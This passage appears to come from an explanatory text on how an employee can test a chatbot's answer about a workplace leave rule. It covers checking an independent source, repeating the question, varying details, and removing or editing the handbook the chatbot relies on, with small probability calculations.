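| Remove the handbook and ask again | Answer changes: it depended on having the handbook | Answer stays the same: the model can produce it without the handbook |

**Looking up the rule** is the only one of these checks that can show the claim is true. The source has to be independent of the chatbot's answer. A second chatbot that searches the same old newsletter can repeat the first one's mistake, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. If the employee finds no rule, the claim is unconfirmed, and she still has to ask the personnel department.

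Repeating the question takes little effort but detects only unstable answers. Suppose the chatbot writes "five" 89% of the time and "ten" otherwise. An employee who asks five times will see only "five" with a probability of 0.89⁵, or about 56%, and miss the variation. A chatbot that never retrieves the clause on fixed-term contracts may also give employees on those contracts the same wrong answer every time. Different answers are more informative because "five" and "ten" can't both be the limit, but repetition doesn't show which is right.

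New conversations matter because the model's input would otherwise include its earlier answer, which it might repeat. Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next. Kim and colleagues turned this feature off when they collected ChatGPT's replies, and a user who wants a fair test should do the same.

Changing one detail of the question tests the reason the chatbot gave. But in the example above, two runs of the same question would give different answers about 20% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), so one run of each version proves little. The employee could instead ask each version five times. If every "permanent" run gives five days and every "fixed-term" run gives none, chance is a poor explanation, because if the contract type made no difference, five answers of each kind would split this way only once in 252 times. She can also change a detail that shouldn't matter,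 such as her department, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even trivial changes of wording can alter an answer.

A changed answer still doesn't prove that the chatbot considered her contract the first time. The word "fixed-term" in the new question may have led the retriever to find a clause it had missed before. In that case, the contract type affects the answer only when someone mentions it, and the original explanation could have been a guess.

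The employee can remove the handbook if she uploaded it herself, but usually not if it is in the company's own store. She should also turn off web search, or the chatbot may find another copy. If the chatbot then replies that it can't answer, its original answer depended on the handbook, although the model may have misread it. Even if it answers "five days" again, it may have taken the figure from the handbook the first time.

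A better test, of the kind Abbas and colleagues used, is to change "five" to "three" in a copy of the handbook and ask again. The chatbot is following the text if it now answers "three", but not if it still answers "five".
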